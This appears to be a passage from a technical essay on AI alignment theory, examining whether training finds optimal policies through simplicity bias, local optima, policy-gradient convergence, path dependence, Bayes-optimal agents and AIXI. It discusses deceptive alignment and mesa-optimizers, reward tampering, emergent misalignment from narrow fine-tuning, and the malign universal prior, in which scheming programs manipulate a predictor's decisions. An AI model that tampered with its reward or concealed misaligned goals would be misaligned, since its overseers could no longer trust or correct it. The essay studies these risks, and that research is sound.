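Hubinger answers the objection by arguing that real training favours simple solutions even when a model has capacity to spare. He bases this partly on double descent, which can also occur as networks get larger, with test error peaking near the size at which a network can only just fit its training data. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, he argues that beyond this size many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, so inductive bias can determine which one training finds, and that a bias towards simplicity strongly pushes training towards producing mesa-optimizers. A follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around*, argues that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones.

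*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes evidence that random settings of a large network's weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. It describes work by Mingard and colleagues in which a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity. If the probability halved with every extra bit of complexity, a function 40 bits more complex would be about 1.1 trillion times rarer. The bias is not universal, since Mingard and colleagues also found that putting networks into a more "chaotic" regime weakened it and made generalization worse. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that larger networks often show an additional simplicity bias, which it describes as not yet fully explained.

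This is good evidence against a table that stores the training answers and gives arbitrary outputs for all other inputs, because that is a complex function. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing a complete table from a search procedure, because if both give the same answer to every input, they are the same function and have the same complexity. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, and in an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a model that searches from one that relies on rules of thumb. He concluded that the kind of model training produces depends on which internals the inductive bias favours.

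A bias towards simple functions might extend to how the network computes them. If a search procedure needs precise values for 1,000 weights and a lookup table needs them for a million, the search procedure leaves many more weights free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it. But gradient descent does not pick settings at random, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that it may never reach a search procedure if a partly formed one brings no improvement.

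The kind of simplicity that training favours also matters. The rule "answer yes if an even number of these 20 switches are on" is a very short program, but flipping any one switch changes the answer. According to the 2025 work on time series, transformers typically learn patterns involving a few inputs at a time before patterns involving many, and by that standard the rule is complex. A chess search is similar, because moving one pawn can change the best move. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a related gap in the newer theories of generalization, which define simplicity for individual models but have no proof connecting it to good performance on new data. It also cites an argument that the simplicity bias of standard networks suits image classification but not tables of data. The maze example relies on a preference for short programs, and a preference for simplicity in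 one of these other senses is not enough to support it.

Short programs also save space by repeating the same instructions, which an ordinary feedforward network cannot do. If a search takes ten sequential rounds, training has to learn a separate set of weights for each one. Because the network does a fixed amount of computation per answer, layers used for searching are also unavailable for direct rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers for a similar reason, since it favors working out useful rules during training. Recurrent networks avoid the storage problem by applying the same weights repeatedly. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering also avoid it, because they use the same weights for every new token and can read what they have already written. In these systems, a longer search takes more time but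 needs no more weights.

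## Global optima, local optima and ties between optima

Hubinger and colleagues warn that gradient descent may never reach a search procedure. The same warning applies to any good solution, because training may never find it even if the network can represent it.

A global optimum is a solution that no other solution beats. In the space of behaviours it is an optimal policy, and in the space of a network's parameters it is a setting of the weights that no other setting beats. The best weights may not produce an optimal policy, because the network may be unable to represent one. Even if it can, many weight settings usually produce the same policy. For example, reordering the ten units of a hidden layer gives about 3.6 million settings that all compute the same function.

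A local optimum is a solution that the learning rule cannot improve with the small changes it makes. Suppose a depot has to decide when its van leaves and when its loading crew starts. The reward is 10 if both are early, 6 if both are late and 0 otherwise. One policy makes the two choices independently, with probability p of an early van and q of an early crew, so its expected reward is

10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q)

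The slope with respect to p is 16q − 6, which is negative whenever q is below 0.375, and the same holds with p and q exchanged. If both start at 0.3, gradient ascent keeps lowering them and the reward approaches 6. If both start at 0.4, it raises them and the reward approaches 10.

Another policy could store a separate number for each of the four combinations. Moving probability to "both early" then always helps, and softmax policy gradient with exact slopes approaches 10 from any starting point. The first policy can get stuck even though its environment and reward are the same.

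Perfect optimization is therefore a separate assumption from unlimited steps. With unlimited steps, the first policy ends up at 6 if it starts from 0.3. Someone who assumes a global optimum would predict 10, without explaining how training gets there.

### Exponential-time convergence

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that expected reward is not a concave (dome-shaped) function of the policy's parameters. The convergence proof for softmax policy gradient holds anyway, but it may be of little use to a forecaster because convergence can take a very long time.

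The policy gradient formula multiplies each action's update by the policy's current probability of choosing that action, so an action that has become rare recovers slowly. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, with a step size of 0.1. Raising the better action's probability to one half takes about 5,000 steps from one in a thousand and about 5 million steps from one in a million. The upper bound that Mei and colleagues proved grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability the policy ever gives to an optimal action during training. If that probability falls to one in a million, the bound includes a factor of a trillion.

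Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how bad this can get (this is not the Li of the result on drift after zero loss). They constructed environments with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, when each reward lies between −1 and 1. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds for any γ above 0.96, provided the step size is small and the number of states large enough. Training has every advantage in these environments. The slopes are exact, the policy starts by giving all actions equal probability, and training starts equally often from every state.

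The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead over which rewards matter. It is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 200 for γ = 0.995. Li and colleagues do not give the constants, but if c₂ were 0.05, a horizon of 100 would raise the number of states to the power 2⁵ = 32. For a trillion states, the result would be 10³⁸⁴. At a horizon of 200, the power would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The delay builds up along a chain of states. An action's value in one state depends on what the policy does later, so the best action can look bad until the policy has improved elsewhere. Meanwhile, that action's probability can fall so low that recovery takes far longer than the wait did. In Li and colleagues' chain, each state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number of steps taken by the state two places before it. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places further along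 take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

This is a worst case for one learning rule. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates, gets within ε of the optimum in a number of steps at most proportional to 1/((1 − γ)²ε), however many states there are. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.07, that is about 143,000 steps, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues note that this variant underlies PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes another remedy, a penalty that keeps every action's probability away from zero. With a suitable penalty weight, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states and the horizon. The plain and natural methods both reach an optimal policy in the limit, but in Li and colleagues' environments only the natural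 method would get close in a realistic time.

### A reward that training never finds

Exact slopes account for every possible sequence of actions, however unlikely, while real training estimates the slopes from the sequences the policy has tried. In an online exchange about shard theory, an account of how reinforcement shapes an agent's values, one participant imagined a glitch in the strategy game StarCraft. The glitch would give AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the game, a million points for performing 300 precise actions.

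If the program has a one in ten chance of getting each action right, the whole sequence comes up once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. A trillion tries per second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10²⁹. Assuming ordinary play earns far less than a million points, the globally optimal policy uses the glitch. But the glitch never affects training, because training cannot reinforce a sequence the program has never produced.

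If the chance stayed at 10⁻³⁰⁰ per try, the program would eventually find the glitch given unlimited steps. The participant had not checked the mathematics but suspected that the chance would shrink as the program settled on strategies that already worked. If the chance halved every million tries, for example, the probability of ever finding the glitch would be at most 10⁶ × 10⁻³⁰⁰ × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 2 × 10⁻²⁹⁴, even in an endless training run.

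The program can't reach the glitch because it gets no reward along the way. If the game gave a point for each correct action, the program could learn the sequence one action at a time, in about ten tries each, or 3,000 in total. The same participant compared this to evolution, where wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, but no series of mutations leads to them.

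The figure of 10³⁰⁰ is also correct only if the program guesses each action independently. A system that could read the game's code and notice the bug might perform all 300 actions on purpose, so its chance of success would depend on how well it understood the game. The example is a good reason not to assume that training finds every high-reward strategy, but it is not a general estimate of how likely a capable system is to find one.

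### "Optimized for" and "optimal for"

A policy is optimized for X if training adjusted it to score higher on X. It is optimal for X if no other policy scores higher. A participant in another forum debate over Alex Turner's criticism of older arguments about reinforcement learning drew this distinction. The participant accepted that an agent could get more reward by tampering with the reward process, and that an optimal policy would get at least as much reward as that agent. In the participant's view, the mistake was to assume that training produces the optimal policy. Training optimized AlphaStar for winning, but if the glitch existed, AlphaStar would be far from optimal for points.

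The participant gave several reasons why people had not distinguished between the two. Optimal agents are easier to reason about, and they might resemble powerful future systems more than today's systems do. Some leading algorithms of the mid-2010s also contained a component that searched for actions with a high predicted value. A third phrase, "optimizing for", is relevant here because it describes how a policy chooses its actions.

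| Phrase | What it describes | Example that fits only this phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for X | The training that produced the policy | A depot's policy that training for punctuality has left at "always courier A", although courier B is better |
| Optimal for X | The policy's score compared with that of every other policy | A handwritten table containing the best move for every position in a simple game |
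| Optimizing for X | How the policy chooses actions | A handwritten chess program that searches for winning moves but looks too few moves ahead to play perfectly |

The participant also warned against the opposite error. Policy gradient training simply makes rewarded sequences of actions more likely, but that doesn't mean it can never produce a system that plans and optimizes.

### Ties between optima

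Even if training reaches a global optimum, there may be many, and training finds only one of them. If every optimal model has some property, the trained model has it too, but if only some do, knowing that the trained model is optimal isn't enough to tell whether it has the property. A single harmful optimal model refutes the claim that all optimal models are safe, but it doesn't show that training would produce that model. Counting the harmful optimal models doesn't show how likely training is to produce one, unless there is some reason to think that training is equally likely to produce any optimal model.

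Real training tends to stop at a nearly optimal model. The set of such models is even larger than the set of exactly optimal ones, and it can include policies like the corner-seeking mouse that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe.

Suppose couriers A and B are both always on time, so that every way of dividing the work between them is optimal. The depot's policy favours whichever courier it has used more, choosing A with probability

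(1 + A's deliveries so far) / (2 + all deliveries so far)

In every run, A's share of the work settles to a fixed value, but that value is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. Early deliveries have a lasting effect. If A happens to make eight of the first ten, its final share will be 75% on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. In contrast, the two-weight regression model with slight weight decay ends near (0.5, 0.5) wherever it starts.

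### High and low path dependence

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger used this contrast. With high path dependence, different training runs can converge to very different models, depending on the route each one takes. With low path dependence, similar training processes converge to essentially the same simple solution, regardless of what happens early on. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were plausible, with a continuum between them.

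As evidence for high path dependence, he cited copies of the language model BERT that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the same data, which performed alike on some tests and completely differently on others. He also cited reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in the next. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which networks eventually arrive at an exact algorithm whatever they did before. He also cited Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent produces a given function about as often as one would find it by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data.

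Grokking in modular arithmetic doesn't show what would happen with two rules of similar simplicity, such as "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end". The exact rule in modular arithmetic is probably much simpler than its rivals, so we should expect runs to agree on it.

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger split path dependence into eight properties that could vary separately. They asked, among other things, how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one and how well one run predicts another. They left open whether training that is predictable in one of these ways is unpredictable in the other. In the courier example, a half-trained model predicts the finished one well, but one run predicts another poorly. The reverse was true of the ten grokking runs with a weight decay of 1.0. All ten generalized in the end, but someone checking soon after memorization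 would have expected them not to.

The first question matters for safety testing, because a developer might be able to examine a model's goals only while the model is still fairly simple. In their post, Hubinger and Hebbar described high and low path dependence as different "worlds", but one reply argued that path dependence probably differs between training processes and that developers could try to choose it. The reply also noted that low path dependence is hard to establish, since it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

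### Evidence from repeated training runs

There is some reason to expect language models trained to predict text to agree with each other on the training distribution. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model gives each next token its true probability, so every perfect model would make the same predictions there. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, covering five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They generally followed very similar courses, apart from a few outliers.

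*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between models' predictions, using five seeds of each size. The models became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare tokens, models ended further apart than they had started. The models' average prediction error fell throughout, so they were getting better at predicting the data even while they were moving apart.

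Runs that perform almost equally on data like their training data can differ much more on other kinds of data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model on 460 hours of clean recordings, using six seeds. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different speech collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest. All six runs began from identical weights, so the differences came from later randomness, probably largely from the order of the data.

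The main measure of unequal accuracy between ethnic groups varied 20% more across four seeds after three training passes than after one. Using 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it.

Studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow data such as insecure code makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, have mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one. Counting significant results may exaggerate the difference between runs. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three, showed effects in the same direction with both seeds, 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale.

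Their results also show that a property can change late in training. After 8 of 40 steps, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the coding task with either seed but still showed no significant misalignment. A developer who relied on a test at that point would have wrongly expected the finished model to show none either.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training to a different local optimum. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules and looked for runs that were better aligned than others despite an equal or lower training loss. They found no meaningful difference. This is some evidence of low path dependence, but all the runs began from the same model and used the same narrow dataset. Zhang and colleagues add that the runs may have reached different local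 optima that all produce misaligned models.

Earlier training can matter more when the stages have different goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach one coloured shape in a maze, then another. After the second stage, the agents still preferred features of the first shape, even when the second stage had not rewarded those features. If the two shapes shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second shape's new features. Swapping the two stages could then significantly change the agents' final preferences.

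Reinforcement learning results can also vary a great deal when only the seed changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports how far a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning in three runs for each of two rewards. The runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with a reward based on accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with one based on faithful reasoning. The averages differ by about 0.06, while the three accuracy runs span 0.18, so a researcher who trained once with each reward could easily have mistaken chance for an effect of the reward.

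Model size may reduce some kinds of path dependence. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), early training on randomly labelled pictures made small image classifiers worse at fitting later data, but affected wider networks less. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists three possible sources of such effects: information that the optimizer carries over from earlier steps, the order of the examples, and the path the weights have taken. Researchers have no agreed test for telling these sources apart.

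## Bayes-optimal predictors and agents

Researchers sometimes call training Bayesian, partly because Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent resembles a random draw from the weights that fit the data. A Bayesian reasoner starts with prior probabilities for a set of hypotheses, then gets a posterior by raising the probability of those that predicted the evidence well and lowering the rest. People use "Bayesian" to describe three different things: how training picks a network's weights, how a finished network makes predictions, and an ideal agent, which is Bayesian by definition.

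The claim about weights is that training lands on a setting w with probability

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n L̂(w))

where φ(w) is the prior probability of w (roughly, its chance of coming up when the developer initializes the network at random), n is the number of examples and L̂ is the average log loss on them.

The claim about predictions takes the weights as given. The network behaves as if it were weighing hypotheses θ about the task in front of it:

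P(next | past) = Σ over θ of P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past)

The definition of a Bayes-optimal agent starts from a prior probability P(ν) for each possible environment ν. Such an agent follows any policy π that maximizes

Σ over ν of P(ν) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of π in ν.

A single network drawn from a posterior can behave differently from a predictor that averages over the posterior. Suppose 99% of the posterior over weights belongs to networks that would approve a certain loan application, and 1% to networks that would reject it. If training draws one network from this posterior, one run in a hundred produces a network that always rejects the application. A predictor that averaged over the posterior would give "approve" a probability of 99% in every run.

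### An agent that never tries the better arm

In a two-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays either 1 or nothing. There is a 10% chance that B is good and pays 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is bad and pays 10% of the time.

With two steps to play, choosing A twice earns 1.0. Trying B first earns an average of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on the first step. If B gives a reward, the probability that it is good rises from 10% to 50%, so its expected reward on the second step is 0.5, the same as A's. If B gives no reward, the agent returns to A. The second step is worth 0.5 either way, for a total of 0.68. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never tries B. If B is good, the agent still earns 1.0, while an agent that knew B was good would earn 1.8 on average.

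With more steps, there is more time to use what the first try reveals.

| Steps | Always A | Try B first, then play optimally | Bayes-optimal first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.68 | A |
| 12 | 6.0 | 5.99 | A |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6.52 | B |
| 100 | 50 | 53.1 | B |

Even with 100 steps, the agent abandons B if the first try fails. One failure cuts the probability that B is good to 1.2%, and a second try would be worthwhile only if at least about 114 steps were left.

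Playing forever doesn't fix this if the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the agent never tries B. With γ = 0.99, it starts with B but permanently drops it as soon as failures outnumber successes, and so learns nothing more about it. This happens in one run in nine even when B is the good arm. No other agent has a higher expected discounted reward across bandits with these odds, but when B is the good arm, an agent that never tries it or has dropped it earns 0.5 a step forever when it could earn 0.9.

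### AIXI and its dependence on the prior

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, applies the same definition to every environment a computer program could describe. A common choice of prior gives environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, picks the actions with the highest expected reward under this mixture, whether the reward comes from doing a task or from seizing control of the reward signal.

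In pure prediction, a poor prior adds only limited loss. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard bound: a Bayesian predictor's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knew the true hypothesis θ* from the start by at most −log₂ P(θ*) bits. If the prior gives θ* a probability of one in a million, the extra loss is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence.

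Agents have no such protection, because their actions determine what evidence they see. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. They credit Laurent Orseau with showing, in 2010 and 2013, that AIXI does not become optimal in every computable environment, even in the long run.

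They then proved that the choice of prior can make AIXI behave in almost any way. The proof starts with any computable policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the weighted average of all the environments. They construct a new environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2.

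While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift their relative weights. Their normalized weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for the punishing environment and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the value of a policy can range from 0 to 1, departing from π has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice as long as π's expected value exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01, the agent would keep following any π whose expected value stayed above a hundredth of the maximum.

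Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a bandit problem, it can make AIXI keep pulling any arm whose average reward is positive. In a game of predicting bits, it can make AIXI keep to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward is unaffected, because it gives no weight to later losses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting.

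The dogmatic prior is hard to dismiss as one nobody would choose. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a language with this prior built in need not look strange. At ε = 0.01, programs from the ordinary language need only 7 extra bits to run in it. Leike and Hutter think such languages should count as unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one. Weaker standards of success don't help either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any rival there is a computable environment that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival.

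However, a Bayes-optimal agent approaches optimal behaviour in ergodic MDPs, which have no traps, if its horizon grows without limit. The bandit has no traps, so an agent whose horizon kept growing would eventually return to B after any run of failures.

Elsewhere, the usual remedy is to add exploration that the prior doesn't recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every computable environment. To achieve this, BayesExp must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about curious agents describes a possible consequence of such exploration.

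### Agents trained on many tasks

Developers can also train a network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour without writing down a prior. In the version of meta-learning that Ortega and colleagues review, each training episode begins by drawing a task θ at random. The network never learns which task it got, but it has a memory that lasts until the episode ends. If the network gives a sequence τ the probability π(τ), its expected log loss is

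−Σ over τ of P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ over θ of P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

This is lowest when π(τ) = P(τ), which is the Bayesian mixture. The prior is simply how often each task came up in training.

If a coin's unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), or 60% after two heads in three tosses. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the theoretical one, which has one state for each combination of heads and tails counts.

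Training on reward in the same way gives a Bayes-optimal agent. If a developer trained on two-step bandits and one in ten had a good arm B, perfect training would produce an agent that never tries B. But if the developer used the same bandits to train the network to imitate experts who know which bandit they face, the result would be a Thompson sampler. It would choose B on 10% of first steps, because one expert in ten does. It would get less reward over two steps, but if it kept playing, it would never permanently abandon a good arm B.

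In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit problems whose optimal solutions they could calculate. They trained ten networks per task, using episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal solutions. The runs differed early in training and then converged in much the same way.

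They also compared the internals by learning to translate one system's memory states into the other's. Translating from the networks to the Bayes-optimal agents worked well, but the reverse translation often gave noticeably different outputs. They suspect that the networks store more information than the task requires. A Bayes-optimal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a network may be in different states. Systems with the same behaviour can therefore compute it differently, as the lookup table and the search procedure do.

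The match depends on conditions that these small tasks were chosen to satisfy. Mikulik and colleagues say the network must be able to represent an optimal policy and training must converge to one. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimum.

A developer may not want even a perfectly Bayes-optimal agent. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents maximize only expected reward and treat estimated odds like known odds. For example, after one success and with one step left, the bandit agent is indifferent between A's certain 0.5 and a gamble on B, whose odds it only partly knows. The paper describes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to risk and to their own uncertainty about the odds.

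### Two Bayesian solutions to one problem

A network can behave like a Bayesian predictor with a prior other than the one its training data imply. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks. Each task had a hidden list of eight weights, and the transformer had to predict the next answer from up to 16 noisy examples in its input. Every training sequence was new, but the tasks came from a fixed set of M weight lists.

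The best predictor for the training distribution puts its whole prior on those M lists. It averages them, weighting list w⁽ⁱ⁾ in proportion to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of w⁽ⁱ⁾ on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for all possible tasks starts instead from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior over every list, and its estimate is ridge regression, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X contains the example inputs and y their answers.

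Suppose each task has a single weight, the training set contains only the weights 1 and −1, σ² is 0.25, and the transformer is given a new task whose weight is 0.5. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the predictor with the narrow prior estimates the weight at 0.96, and ridge regression estimates it at 0.4. With more such examples, the narrow predictor's estimate approaches 1, while ridge regression's approaches 0.5.

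Raventós and colleagues' transformers behaved like the narrow predictor when trained on up to about 64 tasks. With many more tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and could solve new ones. Below a threshold of between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000), training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the narrow predictor. Above the threshold, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the narrow predictor has a lower training loss. Anyone who assumed that training approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution would have predicted the wrong direction above the threshold.

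The direction might eventually reverse. Raventós and colleagues trained smaller transformers for two million steps and saw no sign of this, but they acknowledge that their runs were finite and used a learning rate that shrank over time. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small transformer deeper or wider raised it.

Below the threshold, the small transformers often moved towards ridge regression first and towards the narrow predictor later. The time of this turning point grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many tasks would delay it about ninefold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same two solutions in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. One solution has a prior over the tasks seen, and the other has a prior over the true task distribution.

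### Training as a draw from a posterior

The order in which these solutions appear fits a theory about the posterior over weights. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference for models where many weight settings give the same function. Suppose one region of weights contains a simple solution and another contains a more complex solution with a lower loss. After n examples, the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

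c · ln n − g · n

Here g is the simple solution's extra loss per example, and c is the difference in complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient. Solutions in broad, flat basins have low coefficients.

If c is 10 and g is 0.001, the posterior favours the simple solution until n reaches about 117,000. If g is 0.0001, it does so until about 1.4 million. With unlimited data the posterior always favours the more accurate solution, but ln n grows so slowly that a real dataset can be far from that limit. If the two solutions fit the training distribution equally well, g is zero and more data only strengthens the preference for the simple one. This is one of the few ways an idealization breaks ties between optima.

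All of this describes a posterior, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours. Their evidence that the two are connected includes a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers learning regression tasks first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated coefficient, and then converged to the memorizing one. The number of training steps seemed to act like n. The results of Raventós and colleagues above their threshold are also compatible with this, if g was so small that training ended before the change to the memorizing solution.

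Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a simple, misaligned solution could beat a complex, aligned one even when the data uniquely specify the aligned behaviour. The formula allows this, but they don't estimate g or c for anything resembling a model's values, so they haven't shown that it's likely.

### The malign universal prior

John Maxwell's example of a failure that appears only in the limit was the malign universal prior of Solomonoff induction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the argument for it in 2016, and it runs roughly as follows:

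1. Some short programs simulate an entire universe and read off data from some location in it.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They could arrange for the data at an easily described location to match what that person has observed, so that the program containing them keeps its weight.
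4. At a moment that matters to them, they could change the data and so influence the decision.

An honest program also has to describe a universe and the exact place in it where the predictor's data come from, which may take many bits. The beings can work out which predictions are worth influencing, so their program doesn't need to specify that place. If this saves 10 bits, the malign program gets about a thousand times the honest one's weight. Before the decisive moment, no evidence can distinguish the two, just as nothing the dogmatic agent observes can count against the punishing environment.

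The bound on a Bayesian predictor's total loss still holds. If the honest program has a thousand-to-one disadvantage, the predictor loses at most about 10 bits more than that program would. One confident error can use up most of those 10 bits, so the predictor would not be wrong often. But the bound doesn't limit how much damage an error does, and here the beings choose when the error occurs.

Christiano's argument relies on unlimited computation. A program that simulates a universe until life evolves is short but takes an enormous number of steps to run, and the universal prior penalizes only length. If a prior also subtracted one bit for every doubling of the running time, a program that needed 10¹⁰⁰ steps would lose 332 bits, far more than the 10 it had saved. The penalty would also apply to an exact simulation of our own universe, so it favours approximations that need less computation,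 which may be too limited to contain scheming inhabitants. Nobody can calculate the relevant program lengths, so the size and even the direction of the 10-bit advantage are guesses.

Michael Cohen, who helped prove the theorem about curious agents, proposed a remedy for a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. The learner keeps every model of the demonstrator whose posterior weight is above some threshold relative to the leading models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

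For example, suppose an honest model gives action X a 90% probability and action Y 10%. A malign model has agreed with it so far but now gives Y 100%. The minimum across the two models is 0% for X and 10% for Y, so the learner asks for help 90% of the time and takes Y no more often than the demonstrator would. The answer then counts against whichever model was wrong. As long as the honest model stays in the set, requests for help become rare.

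This proviso can require a very low threshold. If malign models start with a thousand times the weight of the honest one, the threshold has to be below a thousandth. If their advantage is 100 bits, it has to be below 10⁻³⁰, and the set may contain so many wrong models that the learner could ask for help for an impractically long time.

In an online debate about the proposal, a critic added that deep learning produces one model rather than a set of weighted models, and that a correct model elsewhere in the family doesn't help if training finds a harmful one first. A defender suggested addressing this with meta-learning, by training a network on many artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior so that it learns to abstain when plausible hypotheses disagree. If the real world were like another draw from the same prior, the network could not distinguish training from use.

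The critic replied that a competitive system would need real-world data, which would reveal the difference, and that later training on this data would outweigh whatever the system had learned from the artificial environments. The defender took this to mean that the proposal's main weakness was the assumption that reality resembles a draw from the prior, not the gap between deep learning and Bayesian inference. The critic agreed, under that definition, but seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

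## Taking several limits at once, and in which order

People arguing about advanced AI often treat several quantities as unlimited at once, for example by imagining an enormous network trained for a very long time. Their conclusion can then depend on which limit they take first. The fraction t/(t + n) is a simple example. If t goes to infinity while n stays fixed, the fraction approaches 1, and the limit remains 1 when n then goes to infinity. Taking the limits in the opposite order gives 0. If t and n grow together with t = 3n, the fraction is always 0.75, and other fixed ratios of t to n give the other values between 0 and 1.

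Exploration works the same way. Suppose an agent tries some action with probability e on each step, independently, for T steps. The probability that it tries the action at least once is

1 − (1 − e)^T

This probability approaches certainty as T grows with e fixed above zero, and approaches zero as e shrinks with T fixed. If e = 1/T, it approaches about 63% as T grows. When e is small, only the product eT matters, as these figures for e = 0.000001 show.

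| Steps T | eT | Chance of trying the action |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

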